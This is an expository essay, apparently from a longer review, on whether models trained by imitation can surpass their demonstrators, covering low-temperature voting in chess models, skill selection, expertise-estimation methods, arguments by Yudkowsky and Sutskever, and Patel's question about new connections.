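Skill denoising and skill selection can both make a model outperform all of its demonstrators without rewards, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check. Denoising assumes that people who don't know an answer are wrong in different ways, and selection assumes that people mostly write about what they know.

### Low temperature as a vote

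An exact clone repeats its demonstrators' mistakes as often as they made them. Whoever runs the model can change this by lowering a setting called the temperature, $\tau$. If $q(y)$ is the model's original probability for answer $y$, most software computes

$$q_\tau(y)=\frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}q(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable answer, and the model's choice becomes "greedy". Zhang and colleagues print a slightly different formula,

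$$\operatorname{softmax}(q;\tau)_y=\frac{\exp(q_y/\tau)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(q_{y'}/\tau)},$$

which takes the probabilities themselves as inputs where the usual version takes their logarithms. It does not return the original distribution at $\tau=1$. Both formulas have the same limit at zero, though, and the proofs rely only on that limit.

Suppose the demonstrators give the right answer 40% of the time. In one case their mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, at 6% each. In the other, all the mistakes are the same misconception, at 60%. The usual formula gives these shares of correct answers:

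| Temperature | Mistakes spread over ten answers | One shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The demonstrators are equally accurate in both columns. Lowering the temperature makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, so a model trained on mediocre demonstrators becomes perfect or hopeless depending only on how their mistakes are distributed.

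Zhang and colleagues prove three results about this. In Proposition 2, they show that greedy choice beats the best demonstrator on a test if and only if sampling at every temperature below some positive threshold does too. Expected reward is a weighted sum over a finite set of answers, and as the temperature falls, the weights approach those of greedy choice, so the expected reward approaches the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is strictly above the best demonstrator's, the expected reward is too at temperatures close enough to zero. The question is therefore whether the most common answer is better, on average, than the best demonstrator's answer.

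Proposition 3 applies this to a single demonstrator who picks an answer at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise answers perfectly:

$$f_\rho(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho}{|\mathcal Y|}+(1-\rho)\,f^*(y\mid x),$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible answers and $f^*$ is the perfect answerer. The left column of the table is such a case, with 11 possible answers and $\rho=0.66$. The right answer always leads, so a low-temperature model is better than the person it learned from, even though there was only one. This works because the demonstrator makes a fresh mistake each time. A person who holds the same false belief every time the question comes up gives the model nothing to average out.

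Proposition 4 returns to the $k$ specialists who are each perfect in one subject and guess in the others. If a question has one right answer, the mixture gives it probability

$$\frac{1}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k\,|\mathcal Y|},$$

and gives each wrong answer only the second term. With ten specialists and 11 possible answers, the right answer gets about 18% and each wrong one about 8%. Nine of the ten people are guessing, but their guesses cancel and the one who knows decides the vote. It does not take much to upset this. If each of the nine gives one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and spreads the rest of their guesses evenly, that answer gets 18.0% against 17.2% for the right one, and the greedy model is wrong every time.

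The usual name for this effect, "majority vote", is slightly imprecise because the winning action needs only the largest share of the vote. Demonstrators can also split their votes, since each contributes a whole distribution over actions. Zhang and colleagues illustrate why that matters with two demonstrators who each prefer a different bad action. Suppose the correct action is to go straight, and one demonstrator goes left 55% of the time, straight 40% and right 5%, while the other swaps the left and right percentages. Their average goes straight 40% of the time and left or right 30% each. A greedy model, which always takes the most likely action, would therefore go straight if it copied both demonstrators, but would choose the wrong action if it copied either one alone.

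### A chess model stronger than its players

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models, called ChessFormers, on the text of games from the website Lichess, which hosted about a billion games between January and October 2023. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character of a game record. The models were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings, but each record ended with the result of the game. The researchers trained three versions only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

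To rate the models, the team had each play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At the original sampling temperature, no model was stronger than its cap. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500. The model capped at 1000 was therefore 450 to 500 rating points stronger than the best players in its training data, and a player with a 450-point advantage is expected to score about 93% of the available game points. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

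To find where the gain came from, the team took 100 games that the 1000-capped model played at low temperature. For every move it made, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at normal temperature and had Stockfish evaluate all of them. The low-temperature move raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. It matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at normal temperature. The chance of winning changed little in most positions but rose by more than five points in some. In one position, the queen can capture a bishop or a rook but would be lost on the next turn. Lowering the temperature moves the probability from those captures to a safe one that also gives check. This fits the voting account well. Weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, and if they blunder in different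 ways, the most common move is seldom a blunder.

The account also has to explain why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors. Better players' remaining mistakes would then be things that most of them get wrong together. To check this, the team measured how varied the players' moves were in each position, using the entropy of the moves divided by its largest possible value:

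$$\mathcal H(x)=\frac{-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log_2 p(y\mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal Y|}.$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$ in position $x$, and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of legal moves. The score is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating cap rose, as the explanation predicts.

That support is weaker than it may appear. The measurement covers only positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 3,000 per dataset. These come from openings, the early middlegame and endgames, so most of the middlegame, where many games are decided, is missing. Entropy also counts variety among good moves as much as variety among bad ones, but only variety among bad moves matters for a vote. A simpler explanation is that 1500 may be close to the limit for a 50-million-parameter model that is not given the board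 position. The first two models ended up about equally strong although their training players differed by 300 points. Training a much larger model on the 1500-capped games would help to decide between the two explanations.

Two smaller experiments agree with the chess result. In a simulation with five labelers, each using a distorted version of the true rule for sorting points into ten classes, a simple model outperformed the best labeler when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Lowering the temperature of ready-made language models also improved their answers on a reading-comprehension test. Nobody knows how the people who wrote those models' training data would have scored on the test, so this second experiment shows denoising but can't establish transcendence.

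Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not have devised, or that low temperature produces new abstract reasoning. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* goes further and treats the paper as evidence about collective intelligence. On this reading, the intelligence is mostly in the crowd of players, and the model is a way to extract what they jointly know. That seems right for this mechanism, because in a position that the players have faced, greedy choice can only return a move that some of them already make. The resulting game may still be one that nobody has played, because no single player makes the common choice forty times in a row.

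### When mistakes are beliefs

Chess blunders are often slips that a player may not repeat, while written errors are more often beliefs that an author repeats. To study errors of this second kind, Abreu and colleagues took a real database of facts, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links between them, and replaced all the names with invented ones so that no model could already have learned the facts. They gave each simulated demonstrator its own copy of the database. Each fact in a copy was correct with probability $c$, and otherwise they swapped in a different entity of the same type, such as another person or country. The demonstrators then wrote paragraphs from their own copies, and the team trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs.

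With 100 demonstrators who were each correct on 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly under greedy decoding, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. On a typical fact, about 20 demonstrators give the correct answer and the other 80 are scattered over many wrong ones, so the correct answer is the most common. The gain came from having many demonstrators, since more text from just one would only have repeated the same errors.

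The design guarantees that errors scatter, because each demonstrator's errors are drawn independently. Abreu and colleagues say that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and that their errors are rarely uncorrelated. With a very large number of demonstrators, a greedy model's score is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. If a misconception is the most common answer to 30% of the questions, the model scores 70%, and adding demonstrators or text won't change that. It still outperforms all its demonstrators if the best of them scores below 70%. Voting is therefore most useful when the demonstrators are all mediocre and make unrelated errors. It helps least, and can do harm, when a few of them know something that the rest get wrong in the same way.

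None of these studies measures how often the right answer is the most common one in real text, and this surely varies by subject. Spelling is a favorable case, since there are many ways to misspell a word and one accepted spelling. Popular myths about health or history are an unfavorable case almost by definition, since many people repeat the same wrong answer.

### When there are no votes to count

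A vote also requires several people to answer the same question. In the experiment with invented facts, each fact came up many times, but in chess, as Zhang and colleagues note, most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data. The model must then be treating similar positions as the same and pooling the votes across them. The improved play suggests that it does this fairly well, but the theory doesn't explain why, because it assumes that every demonstrator covers every input.

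The problem can be severe in long tasks. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study a demonstrator who usually prefers the right action but acts noisily. They prove that for some tasks of $H$ steps, any method that learns only from recordings needs on the order of $2^H$ of them to come close to the demonstrator's greedy policy. This holds even though the demonstrator's first choice leads the second by more than 25 percentage points at every step along the right path, so a vote at any one of those steps would easily identify the first choice.

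Suppose a demonstrator takes the right action 65% of the time at every step, and a single wrong action leaves the correct path permanently. Only about one recording in 5,500 would stay on the path through a 20-step task, and fewer than one in two billion through a 50-step task. The data would then have no votes on what to do in the last steps of the correct path. This is a worst case, since people can recover from errors in most real tasks. Still, the success of denoising on single questions can't be assumed to carry over to long tasks without checking how often the demonstrators recover.

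Asking the demonstrator for advice during training avoids the problem, because the learner can ask about the situations it reaches. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses a similar model of a noisy expert to explain why a student language model often learns more when a teacher model responds to the student's own text than when the student copies a fixed set of the teacher's answers. This kind of training goes well beyond imitating human writing.

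### Writing about what one knows

The discussion so far has assumed that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues point out that without this assumption a model might beat its demonstrators even at normal temperature, and leave the case to later work. Abreu and colleagues take it up for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$. Their Theorem 2.1 gives exact form to the requirement, mentioned earlier, that each should tend to supply more of the data where that person is better. With $r_x$ for expected reward on question $x$ and $g$ for a person's share of the data on it, as before, an exact clone can beat both only if

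$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0.$$

To see where this comes from, note that the clone's reward on $x$ is an average of the two rewards, weighted by the shares. Subtracting the reward of $a$ and then the reward of $b$ gives two requirements:

$$\mathbb E\big[g(b\mid x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb E\big[g(a\mid x)\,(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\big]>0.$$

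The clone must gain something from $b$ that $a$ could not supply, and something from $a$ that $b$ could not supply. Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem. The proof establishes only that this condition is necessary, although the paper's surrounding text sometimes reads as if it were also sufficient.

Take two authors who are right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% on the other's. On a test with equal parts of both subjects, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the clone's score on either subject is

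$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=0.78,$$

so it beats both by 18 points. If each instead writes 80% of the text on the *other's* subject, it scores 42%.

If the first author is instead right 80% of the time on the second author's subject, the theorem's condition still holds, because each author still writes more where they are better. The clone scores 78% on the first author's subject and 88% on the second's, or 83% overall, while the first author scores 85%. The second author improves the clone's answers on their own subject, but not by enough to make up for the errors they add on the first author's.

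Low temperature can help here too. In the first version of the example, suppose each author always gives the same answer to the same question. The owner of a subject then supplies 80% of the text on each question within it, so a greedy model always gives the owner's answer and scores 90%. This is as good as sending each question to the owner of its subject, and it requires no labels identifying the owners.

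Abreu and colleagues tested selection on the same invented facts. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each demonstrator a different accuracy on each cluster. A setting $\alpha$ controlled how closely the demonstrators kept to what they knew. Someone with accuracy $s$ on a cluster wrote down a fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha=0$ demonstrators write about every cluster equally, and at $\alpha=1$ they write about each cluster in proportion to their accuracy on it. In one set of experiments the demonstrators knew 10% of all the facts, and in another they knew only 1%. In both cases the model approached perfect accuracy once there were enough demonstrators, and its accuracy rose steadily with $\alpha$.

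These results are impressive, but the conditions were generous. The experiments used values of $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. Even at 0.8, a demonstrator writes down every fact from a cluster they know perfectly and only a fifth of the facts from a cluster they know nothing about. The errors, moreover, appear to be random swaps as before. The paper motivates selection as the remedy for cases in which non-experts share a misconception, but nothing in this procedure makes them agree on the same wrong answer. So scattered errors were probably doing part of the work here as well. (A further experiment, on questions that need facts from two different demonstrators, belongs to a later section.)

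Abreu and colleagues assume that experts write more about their own subjects than other people do. They call this assumption reasonable but do not measure it. It is very plausible for individuals, since a lawyer surely writes more about law than a dentist does. But the model depends on the total amount of text from experts and non-experts, and experts are rare. If one person in a hundred understands a subject, each expert must write 99 times as much about it as each non-expert for experts to supply half of the text. At the five-to-one ratio above, experts would supply about 5%.

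Whether 5% is enough depends on what the other 95% write. If the non-experts' errors are spread over a hundred different answers, the experts' answer is easily the most common. If a tenth of the non-experts share one error, that error is more common than the right answer, unless enough of the other non-experts also happen to be right. The two assumptions can therefore partly substitute for each other. Experts can be a small minority of the authors if the others disagree among themselves, but where the others agree on something false, the experts have to write more than they do. Experts probably come close to doing this on technical subjects, because few outsiders write about them, but probably not on nutrition or economics.

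### Estimating who is good at what

Voting and selection treat the data as an anonymous pile. If the learner also knows who produced what, it can try to work out whom to trust. Statisticians have estimated the error rates of individual observers in this way since the 1970s. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, brought the idea to imitation learning with a method called ILEED. It models demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ as a blend of the best policy $\pi^*$ and random action:

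$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$, between 0 and 1, is demonstrator $i$'s expertise in situation $s$. The method computes this expertise by comparing a list of skills the situation requires with a list of the demonstrator's skills, and it learns both lists from the data.

Training adjusts the policy and the expertise levels together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If someone's actions in a certain kind of situation look random, training assigns them low expertise there, and those actions have little influence on the policy. Their expertise level rises if their actions follow a consistent pattern that fits what others do. Training uses only the recordings and the name of the person who made each one.

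One of the tests comes close to addressing whether specialists can be combined. Three simulated demonstrators each mastered one of three small tasks: unlocking a door, passing through a gap in a strip of lava, and walking to a target. On the other two tasks, they acted well some of the time and randomly the rest. The table gives average rewards over all three tasks.

| How often demonstrators act well outside their specialty | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
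|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The method outperformed its demonstrators by a wide margin when they were narrow specialists, but fell slightly behind them when they were competent at everything. Even when it outperformed them, it mostly failed to unlock the door, so it combined only two of the three specialties.

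Beliaev and colleagues also ran the method on chess endgames from human players, sorted into five groups by rating. Without seeing the ratings, it ranked the groups correctly, with estimated expertise rising from 0.9207 to 0.9329. The top two groups differed by only 0.0001, so I wouldn't put much weight on their order. On a robot task with human operators, the method averaged 66.4 across different mixtures of good and bad operators, against 61.6 for the strongest form of cloning. These figures do not include the operators' own scores.

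The method's main weakness is that it assumes bad actions are random. It therefore treats consistency as expertise, so people who all make the same mistake look like experts. Like a vote, it can't detect shared mistakes.

Sekhari and colleagues instead identify specialists by their confidence. Their learner can ask several demonstrators what they would do in its current situation, and it builds a separate model of each. In one experiment, the task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, and each demonstrator acted well only while the cart was within a certain range of positions and at random elsewhere. The learner followed whichever demonstrator's modeled preference was strongest, and it outperformed the best demonstrator. With two or more demonstrators, it also beat a variant of MAMBA (the reward-based algorithm described in the previous section), which did not solve the task. MAMBA rates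 demonstrators by how well each would finish the task alone, and none of them could do that here. Knowing who is confident can therefore sometimes be more useful than having rewards. But this test didn't include demonstrators who were confident and wrong, as people often are.

The most recent of these methods, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), deals with demonstrators who share a flaw. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy and the same bad policy, but in different proportions. The method first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action. If Ann follows the good policy 90% of the time and Bob 10%, and both supply equally many recordings, then an action from the good policy is nine times as likely to be Ann's as Bob's. The classifier's predictions therefore help separate the two kinds of action. The method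 then alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each demonstrator's proportion until it has a score for every action.

The learner cannot tell from the recordings alone which of the two kinds is good, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would fit them equally well. This is a minimal case of the previous section's argument for rewards, and very little feedback resolves the ambiguity. An expert checks the labels of five recorded actions, and in further tests a single check worked about as well. The learner then practices in a simulator, using its own scores in place of the true reward and refining them as it goes. The method thus needs demonstrator identities, at least one expert judgment and an environment to practice in, but no true reward. In the main experiments it also received a good estimate of how much of the data came from the good policy. Overstating that share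 hurt performance. In one task, setting it to 20% when the truth was 10% cut the final score from 5,932 to 1,757.

The tests used four simulated bodies learning to move, with six demonstrators each. The demonstrators followed the good policy between 10% and 90% of the time in a wide-range condition, and between 5% and 15% of the time in a poor condition. Pan and colleagues compare their method with other algorithms, not with the best demonstrator, but one can estimate the best demonstrator's score by averaging the scores of the two policies, weighted by how often that demonstrator followed each.

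| Task | Best demonstrator, wide range | Learner, wide range | Best demonstrator, all poor | Learner, all poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,216 | 6,085 | 2,091 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,756 | 8,751 | 5,818 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 310 | 305 | 86 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 5,130 | 3,959 | 1,317 | 2,962 |

By this estimate, the learner beats every demonstrator in all four tasks when all the demonstrators are poor, and in none of the tasks when one demonstrator is already good. As in the chess study and with Beliaev's specialists, demonstrators are much easier to surpass when they leave a lot of room for improvement.

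The poor condition is also the best available test of shared errors. About 90% of its data comes from the same flawed policy, so an algorithm that imitates the majority should learn the flaw. On the ant task, plain cloning scored 1,473 and ILEED 1,377, both close to the flawed policy's 1,266. The new method scored 5,932 using the same recordings, along with practice and the expert's checks. A learner can therefore overcome a mistake that most demonstrators share, provided that some make it less often than others and the learner can tell them apart.

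The demonstrators in these tests differed in how often they acted well but not in which situations they did so, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining specialists. The two policies were also easy to distinguish, since a robot that runs well passes through different positions from one that stumbles. In the wide-range condition, the scores classified more than 99% of the actions correctly before any practice. Text may be harder to classify, because a true sentence and a false one on the same subject can look almost identical, and much of the text on the web does not come with a reliable author's name.

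## The view that a strong predictor must exceed the people it predicts

Choosing the most common answer or the specialist's answer can only produce an answer that some demonstrator already gives. In 2023, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever defended the bolder view that a good enough predictor could become more capable than all the people it predicts.

This view combines three claims: that the training objective lets a model keep reducing its prediction error after it reaches human ability, that real training gets models past that level, and that the extra ability shows in what they write. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could have abilities that its output never reveals.

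### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can write the list easily by picking two primes and multiplying them. But the product comes first on the page, so a model that predicts the text from left to right has to factor it.

Training penalizes a model by $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose an author picks two of the 143 three-digit primes at random and writes their product, followed by the two factors. A model that ignores the product is penalized about 7 bits on the first factor. For a model that can factor, the penalty is at most 1 bit, because it doesn't know which factor comes first, and it gets the second by division. Training therefore favors factoring, which the author never had to do. Yudkowsky did not expect language models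 to manage this for large primes. The example shows only that the training objective can reward skill beyond the author's.

Much ordinary text has the same structure. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the scientists may not have been able to predict. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online answer drafted in 2025, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars without finding the laws that govern its motion. A model that accurately predicted Brahe's next entry would have to contain some equivalent of those laws.

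This is consistent with the earlier proof that exact imitation never beats the best demonstrator. In that proof, a "demonstrator" is the rule that links questions to answers in the data. In the list of primes, that rule always gives the correct factors, even if the person who wrote the list could not have factored the numbers. So a perfect predictor can outperform an author who got the answer by an easier route, such as multiplying or looking through an instrument, but not one who wrote down their own best guess.

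### What the critics accepted

Several critics who replied to Yudkowsky online agreed that the objective doesn't limit a predictor to human ability, but they disputed what follows from that. Yudkowsky had also written that the prediction task is harder than being a human, and one critic answered that tasks can only be compared at a particular level of performance. Predicting every signal that reaches the retina, for example, is also unlimited in difficulty, yet human brains do it fairly well with human intelligence.

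Another reply described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins only a third of its games, the rate expected from random play, has learned nothing about codes.

A model's capacity is also limited, so the model will tend to use it where that reduces the average error most. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard inference that would save 7 bits. Learning to make that inference lowers the average error by 0.0007 bits per token. Learning punctuation slightly better might lower it by 0.01 bits per token, about 14 times as much. The critics added that random human errors are hardly worth predicting, and that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process that causes it, in which case the model copies the flaw.

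Yudkowsky replied that the post was aimed at people who think imitating human text cannot make a system smarter than the people who wrote it. The critics had already agreed with him on that narrower point.

One reply proposed testing where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict how a news story will turn out and, separately, to predict the reasoning of a person thinking the story through. If the imitated reasoning leads to better forecasts than the direct prediction, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps rather than from skill it already needed to predict people.

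### People guessing the next token

Language models passed people at next-token prediction years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages from the web, and showed them the correct token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%.

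Language models also have to give a probability to every possible token, which no person could do for a vocabulary of about 50,000. So in a second game, 54 people saw two candidates, the real next token and one from a small model, and stated how likely each was. By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is less reliable than the first, because people are bad at stating probabilities and could choose from only 11 values.

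Those small models nevertheless wrote less coherent text than people do. As Shlegeris and colleagues explain, a writer needs to find one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A predictor also benefits from tracking details that don't affect quality, such as whether an author writes "color" or "colour", and from remembering many names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict tokens better than people and still be poor at planning. The players were also guessing at other people's sentences, whereas an author usually has some idea of what the next sentence will be. The experiment is good evidence that models exceed people at prediction, but weak evidence about any other task.

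### Ability that the output does not show

A perfect predictor of a weak chess player plays weak moves, because those are the moves the player would make. Yudkowsky compared a predictor to an actress who can guess which mistakes a person will make and perform them without being prone to them herself.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found something like this in Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves for a given player rating. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal state. The probes were about 96% accurate at every rating setting.

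Next, the team retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal state into a move. At settings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they retrained this layer using only the highest setting, the share at the low settings still reached 80.0%. The internal state therefore contained the information needed for the better move even when the model blundered. But the team had chosen positions in which the model already found that move at a high setting, so the experiment recovered only the skill of the stronger players in the data. Each concept also had its own output layer, which usually did worse than the original on positions that involved other concepts.

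A model's play can also weaken when nobody has specified a player rating. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model on 16 million game records without telling it how strong the players were. It won 69.6% of its games against the lowest level of Stockfish, but only 16.7% when the games began with 20 random moves. A probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players, so the model was probably continuing them as weak players would.

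Karvonen then computed the average difference between the model's internal states in high-skill and low-skill games, and added it to the model's state during play. The win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%. From the normal starting position it rose only to 72.3%, and adding too much of the difference made the model output illegal moves and random characters. The change mostly restored strength that the random openings had hidden.

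### Cunningham's five mechanisms

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five ways an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. Two of them, noise and specialization, correspond to the denoising and selection discussed earlier. A third, interpolation, means answering questions that fall between the areas different people know, which is close to skill generalization. The other two, priors and tacit knowledge, could add something that the demonstrators lack even collectively.

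Priors are a learner's expectations about which patterns are likely, and they determine how it extends old data to new cases. A model with better priors than the people who wrote its training data might find a cycle in astronomical records that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham points out that this advantage would appear only with the right prompt. If the model is asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it should answer as a person would, mistakes included. But if it is given the opening words of an observation record for that date, it should complete the record with the better prediction.

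Little evidence supports this mechanism. Research since the 1950s has found that simple statistical formulas beat clinicians at judgments based on a few cues, but Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model beat people because it had better priors. Language models trained on orbits have also failed to apply Newton's mechanics, according to the answer that uses Brahe as its example.

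Tacit knowledge is what people use in their judgments but cannot put into words. In Cunningham's model, an item's quality is a sum over its features, each counted as +1 if present and −1 if absent and multiplied by a weight. Suppose the true weights are 3, −2 and 1. A person's ratings follow these weights exactly, but the person believes the second weight is +2, so they design an item with all three features, which scores 2. A model that has learned to predict the person's ratings can search for the item with the highest predicted rating. That item leaves out the second feature and scores 6.

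Cunningham's real example is a model trained on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been trying to meet the same criteria. This is a plausible way to surpass human authors, but it goes beyond imitation because it searches for summaries using predicted ratings as a reward.

### Asking for a wiser author

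If a model writes as well as the author its prompt implies, a user might ask for a better author. Sutskever argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a user could ask a sufficiently capable network what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people, because predicting them well requires learning how their thoughts and ideas produce their behavior. He said the model could then predict how someone with an unseen combination of characteristics would act, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

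The training objective doesn't determine whether this works, because it fits behavior only at the skill levels that occur in the data. Two models could make the same predictions for every player rated up to 1500 and behave completely differently when given a rating of 2500. Training could produce either one, depending on how the network generalizes, and only experiments can show which.

The chess models in the transcendence study by Zhang and colleagues were not given players' ratings as input, but some other chess models are. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), represents a player's strength by interpolating between one learned vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3,000. One could extrapolate past 3,000, but no training game would show how to play at such a rating.

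Prompting a model with a rating does not always make it play at that level, even when the rating is within the range of the training data. In *ChessGPT* (2023), changing the rating in the prompt barely affected the quality of the moves, possibly because the model had learned one average way of playing. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, had more success using text prompts to adjust a strong, frozen chess network, whose choice of moves changed fairly smoothly with the requested rating. But when they requested ratings far below 600, the lowest in the data, its play became partly stronger again, which they attribute to the frozen network. Strong play in response to a very high rating would therefore prove little, since the strength could also come from that network rather than from the human games.

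The closest test of asking a model for more skill is in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), which describes a chess model that follows written descriptions of a playing style. Measured against Stockfish, an early version played at 1828 without a prompt and between 1765 and 1836 with eight different requests for strong play, which is no improvement. Requests for weak play changed nothing either, and the final version ignored "play like an 800 rated player". The games paired with descriptions in training all came from players rated at least 2200, so the model had little chance to learn what words about strength meant. The result counts against the idea that asking for more skill is enough, but it doesn't show whether a model that had learned a scale of skill could extend it upward.

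Offline reinforcement learning offers a more direct test, because some methods take a desired total reward as an input. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a standard method did best on three datasets from a simulated walking task when the target was 0.8 to 1.0 times the highest total in the data. A modified version handled higher targets better. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) likewise found that higher targets generally helped within a reasonable range, while extreme ones could hurt. In one experiment in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), a learner given a target absent from its data reverted to the usual behavior in that data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that training does not constrain the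 response to a target far above anything in the data. None of these experiments, in chess or in control tasks, shows a learner surpassing the best of its data because it was given a higher target.

Asking a learner for a high reward can also select for luck. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 10, while another gives 100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. Everyone in the data who got 100 chose the second action, so a learner asked for 100 will choose it too, although its average reward is only 5. Similarly, a prompt describing a forecaster with a spectacular record fits lucky forecasters as well as skilled ones.

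Asking for an outcome that does occur in the data is safer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that imitating successful cases gives a conservative improvement, provided that "success" means what one actually cares about. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{success})\propto \pi(a\mid s)\,P(\text{success}\mid s,a),$$

so each action's frequency is multiplied by its success rate. If 20% of people take an action that succeeds 60% of the time, and the rest take one that succeeds 30% of the time, the better action's share rises to a third. Overall success rises from 36% to 40%, well short of the 60% that always choosing the better action would give. An action that nobody in the data took keeps a probability of zero.

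## The view that knowledge from separate authors stays separate

Training data lacks connections that no author has made, just as it lacks actions that nobody took. In August 2023, in the interview *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, although they had memorized nearly everything people have written. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two findings pointed to a cure. Amodei replied that the models were not yet skilled enough but were close, and admitted he had no real answer to why their knowledge was not already an advantage. The question became better known in February 2025, when the economist Alex Tabarrok posted it on the blog Marginal Revolution as *Dwarkesh's Question*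 and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

The question was about the models of early 2025. In June 2026, Patel accepted in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* that AI had since made such a connection in mathematics. That August, METR wrote in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that language models had made novel discoveries in many domains. But the explanations people gave for the earlier failure still matter, because they concern what a model can learn from prediction alone.

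### What training rewards

Patel gives the example of a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency causes something in the brain that resembles a migraine, which suggested treating migraines with magnesium. Suppose one paper describes the deficiency, another describes migraines, and neither mentions the other's subject. The training objective has one term for each token, and each term depends only on the earlier text of the same document. A model can therefore predict both papers perfectly by remembering them, without ever relating them. Relating them improves its predictions only if a third text already makes the connection, in which case the connection is not new.

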